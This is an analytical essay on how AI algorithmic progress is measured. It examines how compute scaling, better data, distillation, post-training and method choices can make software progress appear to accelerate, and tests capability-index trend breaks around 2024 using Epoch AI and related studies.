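The two measurements from the small models can show how much of a measured rate might come from compute growth alone. The transformer's gain rises 4.1-fold as compute rises 30-fold, from 10¹⁵ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The gain therefore grows roughly as compute to the power 0.42 (ln 4.1 / ln 30 = 1.42 / 3.40 = 0.42).

Suppose every developer now adopts one transformer recipe and never changes it. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, the measured gain over the LSTM grows 4.5^0.42 ≈ 1.9x a year. If developers then start building data centres faster and compute grows 10x a year, the measured gain grows 10^0.42 ≈ 2.6x a year. The log growth rate rises from 0.63 to 0.97, a slope ratio of 1.5, even though research has stopped.

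The exponent comes from only two points, but other figures in the paper give similar values. In the revised version, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer's loss, an LSTM therefore needs compute that grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067 = 1.39, so the ratio between them grows with an exponent of 0.39. The extrapolated totals for 2023 and 2025 imply 0.41. The lowest value, 0.34, comes from combining the paper's calculation of apparent progress with an unchanged recipe, 63% a year, with the 4.2x annual growth in compute that it cites.

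| Basis for the exponent | Exponent | Measured gain if compute grows 4.5x a year | Measured gain if compute grows 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two measured points | 0.42 | 1.9x | 2.6x |
| Extrapolated totals, 2023 and 2025 | 0.41 | 1.9x | 2.6x |
| Fitted slopes in the revised paper | 0.39 | 1.8x | 2.5x |
| Apparent progress of 63% a year | 0.34 | 1.7x | 2.2x |

The slope ratio is 1.5 in every row, because the exponent cancels and leaves ln 10 / ln 4.5. If real discoveries added a steady 1.5x a year in both periods, the total log growth rate would rise from 1.04 in the first period to 1.37 in the second, and the slope ratio would fall to 1.3.

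How far this distorts a real estimate depends on the baseline. Relative to an LSTM, the unchanged transformer seems to improve by 63% a year, but relative to an earlier transformer with the same scaling behaviour, it does not improve. The effect should also disappear if an analyst keeps the target capability fixed, because an unchanged recipe needs the same compute to reach it every year. The distortion matters most for estimates of frontier progress, which compare old methods with the newest, largest models.

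A statistical fit might avoid the problem if it includes models of many sizes from each year. A commenter on Steve Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that such a fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. But newer models also tend to be larger, which makes these fits very noisy in practice.

To interpret a trend break in the last few years, we need to know whether recent innovations also depend on scale. The mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, may be one that does. Gundlach and colleagues assigned it a constant gain of 2x, based on other papers. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. In both, the gain kept growing with compute. Forethought also thinks that reinforcement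 learning, which rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, probably works better at scale, but nobody has measured that relationship cleanly.

### How far the small experiments reach

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho's main reservation about the scaling result is that it relies on extrapolation. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so a claim about 10²³ FLOP requires extending the lines by at least five orders of magnitude. Their slopes may change with scale.

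The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. With more tuning, LSTMs might scale better, which would reduce the transformer's advantage. The team also ran no experiments on datasets or post-training, and tried to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023.

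Much of the measured gain disappears when compute is held fixed, but estimates of what remains differ. Forethought estimates that at 10¹⁸ FLOP the gain from 2017 to 2025 would be 155x, rather than 21,400x at the frontier, which lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to 13. The first version of the paper gives only about 20x at 10¹⁸ FLOP. These two estimates imply quite different rates of progress for a developer with a fixed compute budget.

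Scale-dependence cannot explain all recent progress. Ho observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more plausible explanation for that improvement.

### The case that most of the progress is data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that dividing AI progress into compute and algorithms credits algorithms with gains that came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite a practically identical architecture and training setup. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's larger dataset included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what benchmarks test.

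Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as he can tell. Developers pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of websites where models can practise. He suspects this spending is growing about as fast as spending on compute, but says he lacks the data to show it.

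Better data is part of software progress, so the measured gain is still real if Millidge is right. But the rate could then rise without researchers working any faster, for example if a company doubled its payments to specialists.

Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new datasets, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per training run, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a 12x gain, while replacing the model recipe gave 3.7x.

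The separate gains from the recipe and the dataset multiply to 44x, but changing both at once gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, so the two gains must overlap considerably. The measured gain from data also depends on the choice of test. The Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 web pages, probably because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge of ordinary English web text.

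Better data might also matter less in large models. The researchers who ran the experiment suggest that small models gain a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, whereas a large model can learn from good text even when poor text is mixed in. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. So the 12x may not apply to frontier models. The experiment also left out synthetic data and material written by specialists, which are central to Millidge's case.

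The strongest evidence against applying his argument to all published rates is that some don't use benchmarks. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted fixed collections of text, and Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly with that. Gundlach and colleagues explained all but a factor of about three of the estimated 22,000x gain without counting better data. One of the co-authors, replying to readers of Millidge's post, said that the team does not claim data must explain the rest, and that its results do not show that data explains all of it. The data argument therefore applies mainly to benchmark-based estimates, which include most estimates for recent years. Joining an older series based on text prediction to a newer one based on benchmarks could create a bend simply because better data raises benchmark scores more than it improves text prediction.

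Comparing published models rarely shows whether data or algorithms made the difference. A critic of Byrnes noted that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, matched two 2023 model families on a common-sense benchmark with roughly a tenth of the compute, and without distillation or data written to resemble the test. The critic took this as evidence of large gains from algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset contained about 20 times as much book text. Either explanation could be right, because DeepMind's methods and data both differed from the other developers'.

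### Distillation and the missing teacher

Distillation can produce an especially large apparent saving, because the analyst counts the compute used to train the small model but not the large model it learned from (the teacher). Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, while using about 3% of the compute. An analyst who treats the two as equally capable would record a gain of about 33x.

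Suppose the teacher took 1,000 units of training compute and the student 30. Including the teacher, the student required 1,030 units, slightly more than training the teacher alone. If the developer makes ten students from the same teacher, the average falls to 130 units, a gain of 7.7x over the teacher. A company that already has the teacher does save compute, but that doesn't show it could reach the same capability from scratch with 30 units. Synthetic data generated by a larger model creates the same problem.

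Commentators disagree about whether distillation can keep raising the measured rate. One commenter told Byrnes that distillation should give a single large gain when developers first adopt it, and that small models would then improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes replied that better teachers keep making smaller students possible. In his hypothetical example, one developer distils an older Claude model into a 100-billion-parameter student, and another distils a newer Claude into a 40-billion-parameter student that performs just as well.

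Widespread adoption of distillation would cause a jump in measured efficiency. After that, the student models would keep improving because their teachers do. If companies began training much larger teachers, the compute needed for a given capability could fall faster without any change in the pace of research.

Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the rapid progress, however. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data and still found very high rates of progress.

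### What a large headline gain contains

Byrnes distinguishes five kinds of improvement: the core learning algorithm, methods that let models handle long texts, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and new abilities that don't fit a measure of efficiency. He guesses that gains in the core algorithm since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, come to less than 10x in total, or about 30% a year. He thinks hardware-specific engineering can give large savings but not endless exponential gains, since a chip can't be in use more than 100% of the time.

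He tests this account on nanochat, a small public project that matches GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. That is a 600-fold drop in seven years, which he tentatively breaks down as follows:

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Reduces the number of operations needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | No |
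| Engineering for the hardware | 2.5x | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | Yes |
| Better data | 8x | Yes |

The cost fell by 2.5x a year. If the breakdown is right, only 40x (5 × 8) of the total is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, or 1.7x a year. Learning algorithms alone would give less than 1.3x a year.

These are rough guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. His critics think he underrates algorithms. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon, which the critic said gives a gain of about 2x on its own. A co-author replied that those techniques fall outside the period the paper covers. In response to such comments, Byrnes revised his essay and raised his estimate for core algorithms from 3x–5x to 10x.

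The same critic's figures support Byrnes on hardware engineering. Large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical capacity, and that share did not rise steadily. Much of the engineering seems to have gone into keeping it from falling as clusters grew.

Gains from using chips more fully are easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company might report the recovery as a 1.5x software gain. An outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% would count the recovery twice by adding that gain. Byrnes suspects that something like this inflates the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4x a year.

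### What to check before blaming faster research

An analyst has to check whether compute growth, data spending or the use of distillation changed at about the same time as a trend break before attributing the break to faster research.

Compute growth is the easiest explanation to test when developers disclose how much compute they used. An analyst can compare old and new models trained with similar amounts of compute to see whether the acceleration remains. If it appears only among the largest models, bigger training runs are a likely cause.

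An analyst can correct for distillation by dropping the models known to be distilled or by adding a share of the teacher's compute to the student's. Neither correction is complete, because companies often don't say how they trained their small models.

Data spending is harder to see from outside, and a rise in it would not rule out a contribution from AI. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with observing that many past improvements in datasets came from training small models on different selections of data and keeping whichever selection worked best, which automated researchers could do. An analyst who finds that better data caused a bend in the trend therefore has to find out whether people or AI systems improved the data.

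## Comparing rates of progress across periods since 2012

Published rates of software progress seem to climb when listed by date. Algorithmic efficiency in matching AlexNet's performance on photographs improved 1.7x a year from 2012 to 2019. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year for early 2026.

| Models from | Task or test | Yearly factor | Log growth rate |
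|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2019 | Matching AlexNet on photographs | 1.7x | 0.54 |
| 2012–2022 | Labelling photographs, many levels of accuracy | 2.5x | 0.92 |
| 2012–2023 | Predicting text | 2.7x to 3x | 0.99 to 1.10 |
| Up to 2025 | Many benchmarks on one scale | 6x | 1.79 |
| Early 2026 (judgement) | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2.30 |

If every row measured the same thing, the rate of software progress would have doubled by 2023, when AI systems could contribute little to research, and doubled again since.

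The first three periods all begin in 2012, so their figures can be roughly checked against each other. If both image-recognition figures are right, progress between 2019 and 2022 must have run at about 6x a year, because (10 × 0.92 − 7 × 0.54) / 3 = 1.81 and e^1.81 ≈ 6. The gap between the figures is probably due to a difference between the two methods rather than a burst of that size.

### Different tasks, targets and methods

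Rates vary with the task even when the method and the years are similar. Hernandez and Brown found that matching ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier than AlexNet, took 10 times less compute after four years, which is close to the AlexNet rate. But in translation, the transformer matched a system from about a year earlier with 9 times less compute. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor with 8 times less compute, also after about a year. OpenAI repeated its training run for the video game Dota with 5 times less compute after two months, which would compound to about 15,600x a year. Hernandez and Brown put the two games in a separate category because each result came from one group over a short time. Even without the games, the paper's rates range from 1.7x to about 9x a year, nearly as wide a spread as in the table.

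Measured progress also depends on the performance target. Ho and colleagues checked their fitted rate for text prediction by following the compute needed to match three language models. The required compute fell by 1.7x a year for Megatron-LM's level, 4.1x for GPT-2's and 3.3x for Gopher's. In image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* gives a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. The last is equivalent to about 246,000x a year. If analysts choose harder targets for recent models, measured progress can speed up even when research continues at a steady pace.

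AlexNet's low accuracy explains little of why Hernandez and Brown found slower progress than the paper on computer vision did, although the paper gives it as one reason. AlexNet's accuracy on the paper's measure is about 63%, and at 60% the paper still gives a halving time of 7.7 months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16. The paper's other explanation is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with modern software libraries, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

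Small decisions within one method can also change the rate greatly. Ho and colleagues measured training data by the size of the dataset, ignoring how many times a model went through it. When they counted every pass and dropped about 90 models with an unknown number of passes, the halving time fell from 8.4 months to 3.5, raising the yearly gain from 2.7x to 10.8x. When they instead kept those models and assumed one pass for each, the halving time was 9.1 months, or 2.5x a year. The 10.8x rate is higher than any in the table, yet it comes from models released by 2023.

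Some recent estimates are also low. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 3.2x a year on science questions in 2024 and 2025 after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, but this was for running models, not training them. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates algorithmic progress at about 1.6x a year with the dataset and model size held fixed. An analyst who compared only these figures with the earlier 2.7x would conclude that progress had hardly changed or had slowed.

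### Testing 2.7x against 6x

Setting these differences aside, we can ask whether two of the estimates are further apart than their errors would explain. The earlier estimate, for text prediction, is 2.7x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.8x to 6.4x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the later estimate of 6x a year, with a range of 1x to 50x. Their log growth rates are 0.99 and 1.79, which differ by 0.80 and give a slope ratio of 1.8.

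The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its random error. If errors follow a bell curve, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing the width in logs by 3.92 gives the standard error:

- For 2.7x, it is (1.86 − 0.59) / 3.92 = 0.32.
- For 6x, it is (3.91 − 0) / 3.92 = 1.00.
- For the difference between them, it is √(0.32² + 1.00²) = 1.05.

The difference of 0.80 is about three-quarters of its standard error, and analysts usually want a difference about twice its standard error before they rule out chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 2.9, which covers everything from software getting slightly worse each year to progress almost four times as fast as before. With errors of this size, the later estimate would have had to be about 21x a year for the difference to reach about twice its standard error.

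The calculation is approximate. The range of 1x to 50x combines the results from three families of Llama models, so it isn't a true 95% interval. On a log scale, the interval around 2.7x also extends further above that estimate than below it. Using only the half of each interval that faces the other changes the standard error from 1.05 to 1.02, which makes no practical difference.

Other pairs of published figures give different answers:

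| Earlier rate | Later rate | Difference in logs | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7x (1.8x to 6.4x) | 6x (1x to 50x) | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.8 |
| 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 6x (1x to 50x) | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.5 |
| 2.7x (1.8x to 6.4x) | 10x (2x to 50x, 80% interval) | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.0 |
| 2.7x (1.8x to 6.4x) | 20x (7x to 40x) | 2.00 | 0.55 | 3.6 |
| 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 20x (7x to 40x) | 1.90 | 1.06 | 1.8 |

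One pair of estimates passes easily. But the 20x estimate comes from an ordinary regression on the same collection of benchmark scores that gave 6x, and its narrow interval is valid only if the regression's equation is right. If we also use the updated interval for the earlier study, the ratio falls below 2. With several estimates available for each period, an analyst can find an acceleration or not, depending on which ones they choose. Even a clear pass would show only that the two numbers differ, since one concerns text prediction and the other benchmarks.

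### Splitting one dataset by date

Comparing early and late models within one study avoids most of these problems. Ho and colleagues did this by adding a term to their equation that let the rate of progress differ for models published after the start of a chosen year, and they tried each year from 2016 to 2020. The central estimate of the rate was higher after the cutoff in all five cases, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, and that their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

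The five tests largely repeat one comparison, because moving the cutoff by a year leaves most models on the same side of it. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. The largest of several noisy differences will also often look striking by chance, and the study has little data from before 2017. Still, researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, so a real change at that point is plausible.

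The study also found that better software accounted for about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but only about 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that software progress slowed, because software's share can also fall when compute grows faster. Ho and colleagues prefer that explanation because their comparison of progress before and after 2018 showed no slowdown.

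They also tested whether the benefit of extra parameters and data had changed over time, and found almost no change. But in later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, innovations whose gains grow with compute explained most of the efficiency gain. If those experiments are right, the statistical fit did not capture the most important change of the period, so the lack of a clear acceleration in its results is only weak evidence against one.

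*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* assumed a constant rate of progress rather than testing for a change, because the dataset was small and most of its models came from the later years. Estimating a separate level of efficiency for each year would have given very noisy results. The paper warns against concluding that the pace was constant.

### Jumps that people made

Efficiency rose in jumps long before AI systems could do research. Hernandez and Brown list the networks that successively set the record for reaching AlexNet's accuracy with the least compute:

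| Network | Year published | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11x | 2.6x |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21x | 1.9x |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25x | 1.2x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44x | 1.8x |

No network in this list set a record in 2015 or 2016, but two did in 2017, for a combined gain of 4.9x. An analyst who compared 2017 with the previous two years would have seen progress go from nothing to 4.9x a year, although the average over the whole period was 1.7x a year. Some of the unevenness may come from which networks the researchers chose to test.

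Single techniques have also brought large gains. Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, cut the compute needed to match the image classifier Inception by a factor of 14.

For language models, the two main candidates for a break are the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer gives a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2x for the largest training runs (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate they estimate. They calculate that Chinchilla scaling reduces the compute needed by 1.75x for a model the size of GPT-2 and by 4x for one the size of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022. The 4x reduction equals about 17 months of progress. Both gains are far smaller than the ones Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from small models, partly because that analysis compares each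 innovation with a different baseline.

The split at 2017 may have captured the effect of the transformer. Chinchilla scaling came in 2022, after the latest cutoff that Ho and colleagues tried, so their test could not have detected a break then.

A change in measurement can also look like a jump in efficiency. Around the time of the first GPT models, developers began dividing text into fragments of words instead of whole words. In one LSTM, this change alone reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 30%. A year of software progress reduces it by about 10%, so the change could look like more than three years of progress. In the study by Ho and colleagues, adjusting for vocabulary size barely changed the average rate of progress, but the switch could still distort a comparison of the years just before and after it.

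### The jump from reasoning models

The most recent large jump came from reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated its size in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. They compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, the non-reasoning model it was probably based on. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for earlier GPT models, then used it to calculate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o. The gain was about 9x on the science questions in GPQA Diamond.

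Results were similar for Anthropic's models. Comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science and mathematics benchmarks gave gains between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. These estimates assume that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

On a log scale, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Training alone would then account for a gain of roughly 3x, since √10 ≈ 3.2. The drawback of extended thinking is that it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as much text.

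The gain also depends on the task. With its longest thinking time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a mathematics test as on the science questions. A capability index that gives more weight to mathematics would therefore show a larger jump. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one that tests whether a model can guess where a photograph was taken.

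Suppose software progress runs at a steady 3x a year, and reasoning training adds a single gain of 10x. The average rate depends on how long a period the analyst looks at:

| Length of the period | Average yearly factor, with the jump included |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 30x |
| 2 years | 9.5x |
| 3 years | 6.5x |
| 5 years | 4.8x |
| 11 years | 3.7x |

In the year after the jump, the rate is 3x again, so the pace of later research has not changed. Even so, the two-year average is close to the 10x that Ho considers most likely for recent progress.

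Fitting a straight line can exaggerate the effect. If the jump falls in the middle of a two-year period with evenly spaced data, the fitted line rises at about 17x a year rather than 9.5x. That is close to the 16x median MIRI found for catch-up between 2023 and 2025, though the match may be a coincidence. A critic of MIRI's estimate did list the growing use of reasoning training as one reason to think it was too high.

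Real data would show a less obvious jump, because developers adopted reasoning training at different times and kept improving it. A jump that takes two years to spread through the industry looks like a steeper slope until the spread is complete. In August 2025, Ho and Berg expected further large gains over the following year, because researchers had only begun to explore reasoning training.

### More kinds of progress to count

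Post-training hardly existed before 2022, and it advanced quickly in 2024, when developers began to use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The rate of about 3x a year for 2012 to 2023 covers only pre-training, while the 10x figure for early 2026 also includes post-training.

This could produce the entire rise. If pre-training still improves at 3x a year and post-training adds another 3x, which is Anthropic's informal estimate, the total is 9x a year. The log growth rate would double from 1.10 to 2.20 even though pre-training had not sped up. Total progress would be faster, but because of a second line of research, which people could have opened without help from AI.

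It's also unclear whether post-training belongs in a measure of efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* leaves out reinforcement learning because its benefits are hard to express as a reduction in compute. An analyst who does the same will see less acceleration than one who converts every gain in benchmark scores into an equivalent reduction in compute.

The best reason to think that software progress has sped up is that capabilities have improved faster without a matching rise in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its capability index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before. But the gains are clearest in mathematics and programming, where reasoning training helps most. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speedup on a test that gives a model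 only five attempts to submit working code, although it had only about a year of earlier data for that test.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two periods would use the same target, so that a switch to a harder test isn't mistaken for faster progress. It would also use the same method, including the same way of counting data and compute, and cover the same stages of training. It would either leave out post-training in both periods or count its benefits and its compute in both.

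The target is the hardest of these to keep fixed, because benchmarks saturate. Analysts then have to join an old series to a new one, and the two must overlap by some years. Suppose the old method gives 3x a year up to 2023 and the new one gives 6x a year afterwards, an apparent slope ratio of 1.6. If the new method also gives 5x a year for the earlier years, most of the difference comes from the change of method, and the slope ratio under the new method alone is only 1.1.

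Existing data series overlap very little. The main series on text prediction ends in 2023. Epoch AI has extended its capability index back to December 2021, but advises caution with scores from before 2023. Retraining old and new models under the same conditions would fill the gap, at least for small models.

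## Testing a capability index for a change of slope

AI companies now rarely disclose the training compute of their best models, so analysts often have only test scores and release dates. They look first for a trend break in capability, then work out what it implies about algorithmic efficiency. A capability index suits this purpose because it can continue after any single test saturates.

### Two lines that meet

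In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines, joined end to end, to the scores of frontier models. The fit chooses both slopes and the date of the join, so nobody has to guess when the change happened. The procedure flags a change if the ratio of the slopes is above a threshold, here 2. The scores don't need converting to logs, because the index is already roughly linear in the logarithm of compute.

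The researchers tested the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The simulated models improved by about 0.55 units a year, the average pace of the real frontier, and then sped up at a set date. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks, which got harder at a steady pace. They varied the size of the acceleration, the amount of noise and the share of models that sped up.

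With moderate noise and every model speeding up, the procedure detected a doubling within two to three months. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the procedure found a fourfold speedup only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

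Noise is such a problem because a faster trend adds little extra progress at first. If the rate of progress doubles from 0.55 units a year, capability rises only 0.14 units more in three months than it would have on the old trend. The paper gives 0.05 units as an example of the typical random error in a model's capability. An error four times as large would be 0.20 units, which is more than the extra progress.

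The procedure also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still reported one in 38% of runs on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. This is partly because the procedure searches for the date at which a change of slope fits best, and a few lucky releases near the end of a series can create the appearance of one. Ho and colleagues call the method fairly ad hoc and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

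### The break of 2024

On the real scores, the procedure put the break in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 was just under the threshold of 2, so the procedure raised no alarm. When the team added about 100 older benchmark results, the break moved to mid-2024 and the ratio fell to about 1.7.

Other analyses also find a speedup in 2024, but they differ on its month and size. The rise from about 8 to about 15 points a year that Epoch AI reported on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also began in April. The ECI applies the same method to data that Epoch keeps updating, and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration, starting in October 2024, in the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for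 tasks that a model completes half the time.

Reasoning models are the most likely cause, but the first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. The gap could come from fitting two joined lines, which cannot represent a sudden jump. If the jump happened in September, the best-fitting lines may meet some months earlier.

The scores do show a jump. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while the best model without reasoning training, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 135.2. According to Epoch AI, non-reasoning models were improving by about 6 points a year, so the 7.5-point gap equals about 15 months of progress at that rate.

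### Eight curves and four measures

Progress might also accelerate gradually, without a break. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a straight line, another had an optional bend, and a third used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five steepened continuously. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

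Epoch judged the curves by expanding-window validation, which penalizes a curve that fits past models well only because it bends to follow noise. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the error in predicting later ones, then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit stopped at June 2024. The main test was the error over the six months after each cutoff.

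The researchers applied this method to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test. Progress had sped up on the first three, and fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This faster improvement is a trend break, whereas a higher starting level alone would have been a single jump.

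Several of the continuously steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The data are therefore not enough to tell whether progress moved to a new steady pace in 2024 or is still accelerating, although the two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

A single straight line predicted scores best on WeirdML V2, the benchmark that allows only five attempts. The benchmark also gives models no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on this kind of work. But the data include only about a year from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break in the trend.

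Epoch cautions that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use such tasks directly in reinforcement learning, and progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar argument with figures from inside OpenAI. There, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's measure had predicted. Four months of figures from one company can't show that the acceleration was confined to benchmarks, but they are a reason not to assume it was general.

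### From capability to software progress

Converting a capability slope into a rate of software progress requires the equation that Ho and colleagues used for their yearly estimates, C = k · ln F + b. Here C is capability, F is compute, k is the capability gained from each unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the software. Over a year, capability rises by k times the increase in ln F, plus the increase in b.

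Suppose k is 0.168, the paper's average, and training compute grows 4.5x a year, a log growth rate of 1.50. The difference between the paper's total slope of 0.55 and its software slope of 0.297 implies the same growth rate.

1. Compute contributes 0.168 × 1.50 = 0.253 units of capability a year.
2. Before the break, software contributed the remaining 0.352 − 0.253 = 0.099 units. After it, software contributed 0.689 − 0.253 = 0.436.
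3. Dividing by k gives log growth rates of 0.59 and 2.60, so software progress went from 1.8x to 13x a year.

The break in capability understates the break in efficiency. The capability slope roughly doubled, but the log growth rate of efficiency rose 4.4-fold. With compute growing at a constant pace, the whole increase in the slope has to come from software, which supplied less than a third of the slope before the break.

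That conclusion changes if compute growth or k changed too:

| Assumption | Software progress before | Software progress after | Slope ratio for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.168, compute grows 4.5x a year throughout | 1.8x | 13x | 4.4 |
| Compute growth slows to 2x after the break | 1.8x | 30x | 5.8 |
| Compute growth rises to 10x after the break | 1.8x | 6.0x | 3.0 |
| Compute growth rises to 33x after the break | 1.8x | 1.8x | 1.0 |
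| k = 0.12 throughout | 4.2x | 69x | 3.0 |
| k = 0.20 throughout | 1.3x | 7.0x | 7.6 |
| k = 0.22 throughout | 1.1x | 5.1x | 17 |
| k rises from 0.168 to 0.22 at the break | 1.8x | 5.1x | 2.8 |
| k rises from 0.168 to 0.33 at the break | 1.8x | 1.8x | 1.0 |

The values of 0.12 and 0.20 come from individual families of Llama models. The value of 0.22 comes from a fit to all models with known compute. Ho and colleagues expect this value to be too high because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software.

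The capability break would overstate the efficiency break only if compute growth had risen above about 19x a year, which seems unlikely for the final training run. Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress* includes an analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If compute growth slowed after 2024, the true software rate would be higher than 13x. But reasoning models also use a lot of post-training compute that outsiders can't measure, and including it would lower the rate.

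A rise in k is harder to rule out, because reasoning training may be a scale-dependent improvement that makes each extra unit of compute more valuable. A k of 0.33 would explain the whole break, even if b kept rising at its old pace.

The slope ratio for software is also unstable because the earlier software rate is close to zero. Raising k from 0.20 to 0.22, well within its uncertainty, moves the ratio from 7.6 to 17. The increase in the log growth rate varies less. It is 2.0 when k is 0.168, and between 1.5 and 2.8 for constant values of k from 0.22 to 0.12. None of these figures allow for error in the two capability slopes, for which the paper gives no intervals.

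### Frontier scores to December 2026

The faster trend has continued. A December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gives a rate of 15.5 ECI points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. Epoch's later figure for reasoning models since September 2024 is 14 points a year.

The same conversion works in ECI points. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI and 0.84 units above it on the paper's scale, so a k of 0.168 corresponds to 4.0 points. If compute grows 4.5x a year, a gain of 14 points a year implies software progress of about 7x a year, and the interval from 13 to 18 points implies 6x to 20x. Compute growth alone would produce about 6 points a year, which is the rate for non-reasoning models.

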